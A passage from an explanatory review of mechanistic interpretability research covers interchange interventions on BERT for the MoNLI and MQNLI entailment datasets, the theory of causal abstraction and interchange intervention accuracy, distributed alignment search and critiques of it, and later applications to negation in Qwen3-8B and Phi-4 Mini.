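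Even if every clique is of this kind, the four together cover only 9.1 percent of MoNLI's examples, and the largest covers 3.7 percent (again calculated from the paper's counts). The paper doesn't report what share of the 7 million swaps agreed with INFER, a measure that later work named interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

Geiger and colleagues stress that BERT may match INFER on more of MoNLI than they could show, and they give four reasons:

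- They ran the full set of swaps at only one location.
- BERT might store lexrel at different locations for different inputs.
- Whole vectors may be too coarse a unit, and the relevant information might occupy only part of one. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a later method, addresses this.
- The greedy procedure may have missed larger cliques, and an exhaustive search is probably impossible.

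All four are reasons the search may have found too little. None of them concerns whether the vectors in the four cliques carry lexrel or the final answer, so a wider search of the same kind would not answer that question.

### How the claim changed between versions

Geiger and colleagues revised their account of the experiment twice during 2020. In the April draft, they compared the effect of swapping a vector with that of swapping the words in the input. In the trees and elms example, swapping the words would mean putting "pug" and "dog" into the negated sentences. They called the result conclusive evidence that BERT had modular representations, meaning roughly that it handles the relation between two words as a separate part that can be moved from one example to another.

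The April comparison concerns whether a vector can stand in for a pair of words. The term "interchange intervention" appeared in a July revision. The version published in November compares BERT with INFER, treated as a causal model. This makes the hypothesis more specific, because it now also covers which of two relations the vector should contain and what the network should do with it.

The published paper draws a more modest conclusion than the April version. In its title, Geiger and colleagues claim only that the models "partially embed" theories of lexical entailment and negation, and in the text they limit the match to subsets of MoNLI. They describe the intervention method as promising but "not yet formally grounded". Some of the April wording survives in the appendix, where they still describe searching for a "modular representation of lexical entailment".

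## How later work formalised the method and revised the MoNLI result

Geiger and colleagues acknowledged that their 2020 method lacked a formal theory of what a match between BERT and INFER proves about the network. They supplied one in 2021, and a later re-analysis of MoNLI changed what the match appears to mean.

Other researchers were developing similar methods. In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues changed values inside a language model to study how it represents gender bias, and found that a small number of neurons mediate the bias. Many researchers now call the interchange intervention "activation patching". *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* cites both Vig's paper and the MoNLI paper for the technique.

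### What a successful swap proves

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger and colleagues applied constructive abstraction, a concept from the theory of causality, to neural networks. A researcher divides the network's internal values into groups and assigns a group to each variable of a simple algorithm. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if interventions on the groups always have the same effects as the matching interventions on the variables.

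Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores the sum at a location L, and then adds the third. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the answer is 6. The source input is (4, 5, 6), whose first two numbers add up to 9, so changing the stored sum to 9 in the base should give 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12 when the source's vector replaces the base's at L, the swap has succeeded. If this works for every pair of inputs, and a similar test works for the location that holds the third number, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. The MoNLI paper had already used this condition, but the later work defined it precisely.

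### The test on MQNLI

The 2021 paper tried the method on a harder dataset, MQNLI (Multiply Quantified NLI), which Geiger and three colleagues had built from templates in 2019. Its sentences combine quantifiers, negation, adjectives and adverbs. In an example from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), the premise "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". A tree-shaped algorithm labels the examples by comparing corresponding words, then corresponding phrases such as "stale bread" and "bread", and finally whole sentences.

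Geiger and colleagues used the hardest split of the data, in which the training set has only the examples needed to make the test solvable. BERT scored 88.5 percent on the test, and a BiLSTM scored 46.3 percent. The best earlier model, a network built to follow the same tree, had scored 80.2 percent.

The researchers tested whether BERT had learned something like the tree by taking one phrase-level variable at a time and looking for a vector that played its role. For each candidate location, they ran swaps between all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples, a million in total, and looked for the largest clique. They found cliques of significant size in BERT for almost all the variables, and much smaller ones in the BiLSTM. For the relation between the two object phrases ("stale bread" and "bread"), the best location was in BERT's fourth layer, at the adjective in the premise. With probes, the researchers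 could read the same relation at nearly every location they tried, but with swaps they found it at only a few.

The result is good evidence that the two networks work differently, but weaker evidence that BERT follows the whole tree, because each test covered only one variable. The researchers also required only one answer-changing swap in each clique, so most of the swaps in a clique could leave the answer unchanged.

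### From perfect subsets to an average

A clique shows where an algorithm fits perfectly, but it is a poor measure of how well the algorithm fits overall. The four MoNLI cliques contain about 17,000 of the 7 million swaps, or 0.24 percent, so their sizes leave open whether the rest mostly succeeded or mostly failed. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) answers that question by counting the successes. For a set of inputs I and one source per swap, it is

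```
IIA = (1 / |I|²) × Σ 1[ BERT[L(b) → L(s)](b) = INFER[lexrel(b) → lexrel(s)](b) ]
```

The sum runs over every base b and source s in I, and 1[…] is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. If a swap uses k sources at once, the divisor becomes |I|^(k+1). An IIA of 100 percent means that the two answers agree for every swap in the test. On MoNLI, swaps that have no effect score about 50 percent, which is the floor.

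Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the present form of the theory, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2025. They treat a network and an algorithm alike as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule that determines the value of each. They then break constructive abstraction down into three operations, which are easy to follow for INFER and BERT:

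- Marginalization drops the variables that the algorithm doesn't mention, such as BERT's vectors for the other words.
- Variable merge combines several variables into one, such as the 768 numbers at a location into a single lexrel.
- Value merge treats many values as equivalent, so that a huge range of possible vectors counts as just "forward" or "reverse".

An imperfect match counts as an approximate abstraction, and IIA measures how close the match is. The theory also describes other methods, including Vig's, in the same terms. In earlier versions, an intervention replaced the rule for a variable outright, which works if each variable of the algorithm has its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues' main extension is to let an intervention modify the existing rule instead, so it can change one quantity and leave another alone even when the same neurons carry both.

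### Why neurons and whole vectors can both be the wrong unit

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* illustrates the problem with a network that has two inputs and two hidden neurons. It outputs "true" if both inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neurons compute

```
h1 = cos(20°)·x1 − sin(20°)·x2
h2 = sin(20°)·x1 + cos(20°)·x2
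```

and the answer is true if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is positive. The network is always right, but each neuron mixes the two inputs. The table shows what happens when the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true). Copying the first input from the source should make the answer true.

| | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 − 1.8 | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
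| Base with h1 from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Base with the first input's direction from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Swapping the neuron h1 fails, even though the network represents the two inputs separately. Rotating the vector (h1, h2) back by 20 degrees recovers them, and a swap along the first rotated direction succeeds. Swapping the whole vector copies both inputs, so it would give the right answer here only because the second input is the same in the base and the source.

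Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. It swaps only the part of a vector that lies along certain directions, which Doan and colleagues write as

```
h_new = h_base + B Bᵀ (h_source − h_base)
```

The columns of B are the chosen directions, which have length one and are at right angles to each other. The training procedure runs many swaps, compares the network's answers with the algorithm's predictions, and adjusts the directions by gradient descent to reduce the difference. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* proposed using a similar objective to train BERT on the phrase relations in MQNLI. DAS leaves the network unchanged and trains only the directions.

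### DAS on MoNLI

The DAS researchers (Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu, Potts, Icard and Noah Goodman) started with a BERT-base model trained on MNLI and fine-tuned it on MoNLI until it scored 100 percent on both training and test examples. They say they sampled 10,000 examples for this, nearly four times as many as MoNLI has, so some must be repeats or newly constructed pairs.

They looked only at the CLS vector, in layers 7, 9 and 11, and compared three algorithms that all solve the task. One stores negation and lexrel as separate variables, another stores only lexrel, and the third stores the identity of one noun and compares the two nouns later. The table gives the IIA when each variable is assigned 256 of the vector's 768 dimensions.

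| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation and lexrel | 67% | 100% | 86% |
| lexrel alone | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Identity of one noun | 88% | 96% | 88% |

In layer 9, negation and lexrel together reach 100 percent when they take up two thirds of the vector, and 96 percent with only 64 dimensions each. The researchers also tested the set of individual neurons closest to the learned directions, which they call the localist alignment. It scored 51 percent for the two variables together, about what it would score if the swaps had no effect. The information is therefore present, but it is spread across neurons in a way that swapping these neurons doesn't capture.

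The 2020 experiment left open whether the swapped vector carries lexrel or the final answer. If the lexrel directions carried the answer, swapping them between a negated and an affirmative pair would always give the wrong label. With randomly chosen sources, that would be about half the swaps. The 100 percent score rules this out, at least for this BERT and this location.

### The relation splits into two words

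The researchers then searched the lexrel directions for the identity of a single noun. They kept the first rotation fixed and learned a second one within those directions, looking for the noun in half of the dimensions. In layer 9, this succeeded in 97 to 98 percent of swaps. They concluded that the apparent record of the relation is a "data structure" that holds the two words.

This changes the reading of the MoNLI result. If CLS holds both "tree" and "elm", and a later layer computes which is more general, swapping in "pug" and "dog" would change the answer exactly as swapping in a forward relation would. INFER remains a correct abstraction, because value merge lets every pair with a forward relation count as "forward". But BERT may not have compared the nouns by layer 9, although the name lexrel suggests that it has. Even a perfect IIA doesn't show whether a representation contains a variable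 or only the information needed to compute it.

The same analysis gave the opposite result on another task. The researchers trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, with equal objects in both pairs or unequal objects in both. DAS found directions for whether the objects in the first pair are equal, but a search within those directions for the identity of the first object scored only 50 to 51 percent. So that network seems to store whether the objects are equal without storing the objects' identities.

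The comparison may have a weakness, because the two hypotheses about MoNLI make different predictions only when the source's relation differs from the relation between the source's noun and the noun left in the base. Such cases could be rare, since a word like "houseplants" is nearly always the more specific of its pair. Directions that carried only the relation would then also do well on the test for word identity. The equality task doesn't have this problem, because whether an object comes first in a pair is unrelated to whether the pair is equal. A separate score for the swaps where the two predictions differ would help to show whether the problem affects the MoNLI result.

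The DAS scores in the table are also the best of three runs, measured on the same swaps used to learn the rotation. They come from a different BERT from the 2020 one, and describe the CLS vector in layer 9, whereas the original study examined the hypothesis noun in layer 3. The scores make it a serious possibility that the original cliques rest on word identity, but don't show that they do. Word identity might explain why the largest clique covers so few kinds of thing. If the vector at "elm" mostly represents that word, another noun's vector can replace it sensibly only if the new noun has a clear relation to "tree".

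### Objections to learned directions

Learning the directions gives DAS more freedom than choosing among 36 locations, and critics have asked whether it can find variables that aren't there. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raised the main objection in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024). Suppose a direction u tracks some feature but has no effect on the output, while a direction v affects the output but normally stays constant. A search might choose the diagonal between them. If the base and source differ by d along u, a swap along the diagonal moves the vector by d/2 along u and d/2 along v. The movement along v changes the output by activating a normally dormant pathway, so the swap appears to show that the network uses the feature, even though u has no effect on the output.

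Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied the same year that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov's group had trained and evaluated its directions. Geiger co-authored both the published objection and the reply. Wu's point about the definition is fair, but showing that any particular set of directions is free of the problem takes further tests, such as checking whether the directions also work on new inputs.

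In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping between network and algorithm can be any function, then under mild assumptions every network can be matched to every algorithm. They also reached 100 percent IIA with language models whose weights were random. DAS allows only rotations, so the proof doesn't make its MoNLI result meaningless. But the DAS researchers had suggested that more flexible, non-linear mappings might sometimes be better, and Sutter's result shows that if the mapping is unrestricted, a match alone is not evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

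Neither argument applies directly to the whole-vector swaps of 2020. Those swaps insert a complete vector that BERT computed for some input, so there is no diagonal to choose and no mapping to learn, though the inserted vector can still fit poorly with the base's other vectors. The 2020 study had a different kind of freedom because it chose the examples after seeing which swaps worked. The finding about word identity challenges the study more, because a whole vector can encode one or both words as easily as the relation between them.

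### Bringing back the graph

An average does not show where an explanation fails, so in 2026 Li and colleagues returned to the graph of interchangeable inputs. They looked for near-cliques, which are sets of inputs with at least 98 percent of the possible edges between them, and compared the inputs inside and outside these sets.

In one case, Li and colleagues studied how Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, answers questions about who did what. The prompt lists ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asks who filled a certain container. The hypothesis is that the model finds the answer through the position of the relevant statement in the list. When Li and colleagues swapped whole vectors at the last token of the question, in layer 15, only 24 percent of the possible edges were present. The near-clique consisted mainly of questions about the first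 three statements and the last one, while the hypothesis failed for those in the middle.

They then trained classifiers to predict which new prompts the explanation would fit. The prompts selected by a classifier that used only the statement's position had an IIA of 90 percent, and those selected by a classifier that used features from inside the model had an IIA of 98 percent. A similar analysis could show what the 98 examples in MoNLI's largest clique have in common beyond their nouns.

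Near-cliques have the same weakness as cliques when they contain only one value of the variable. In another test, Li and colleagues looked for directions in Llama-3.1-8B that represent the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was 14.3 percent, but English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities formed two groups, each with an IIA of about 98 percent. Swapping one English-speaking city for another shouldn't change the language, so a high score within such a group is weak evidence that the directions represent language. The Gemma result is stronger because its near-clique includes four positions, and swaps between them change the predicted answer.

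### A different algorithm for negation

Doan and colleagues applied DAS to Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct, two of the models that did well on their negation task, without fine-tuning either. Their algorithm replaces lexrel with two main variables. Event matching, m, is 1 if a statement and a claim describe the same event and 0 otherwise. Relative polarity, ρ, is +1 if both are affirmative or both are negated, and −1 otherwise. The claim is true if m × ρ is +1, false if it is −1, and impossible to determine if it is 0. For the statement "John did not visit PlaceA" and the claim "John visited PlaceA", m is 1 and ρ is −1, so the product is −1 and the claim is false.

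For relative polarity, the IIA was between 99.3 and 99.9 percent in both models when the base and source were in the same matching state. Each figure is the lowest score across several kinds of swap, rather than an average that could hide a failure. Directions learned from "did not" also worked for other forms of negation, including "failed to".

When the events match, however, relative polarity and the answer always go together, since +1 means true and −1 means false. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that their directions can't be told apart from a true-or-false decision in that case. To separate the two, they took sources in which the events don't match. Relative polarity still has a value there, but the answer is "cannot be determined". They inserted it into bases where the events do match, with these results:

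| Events match in the source? | Relative polarity in the source | Predicted effect | Phi-4 Mini | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | same as base | answer stays | 85.5% | 98.3–98.4% |
| Yes | opposite | answer reverses | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| No | same as base | answer stays | 1.6–13.5% | 0.1–11.0% |
| No | opposite | answer reverses | 99.6–99.7% | 99.9% |

With an unmatched source, the swap almost always changes the answer, whichever value the source has, so the high scores in the last row are not evidence that relative polarity carries over. Doan and colleagues suggest that the models may compute relative polarity only when the events match, or may represent it differently when they don't. They did not train the directions on unmatched sources with the same relative polarity as the base, so other directions might still transfer better.
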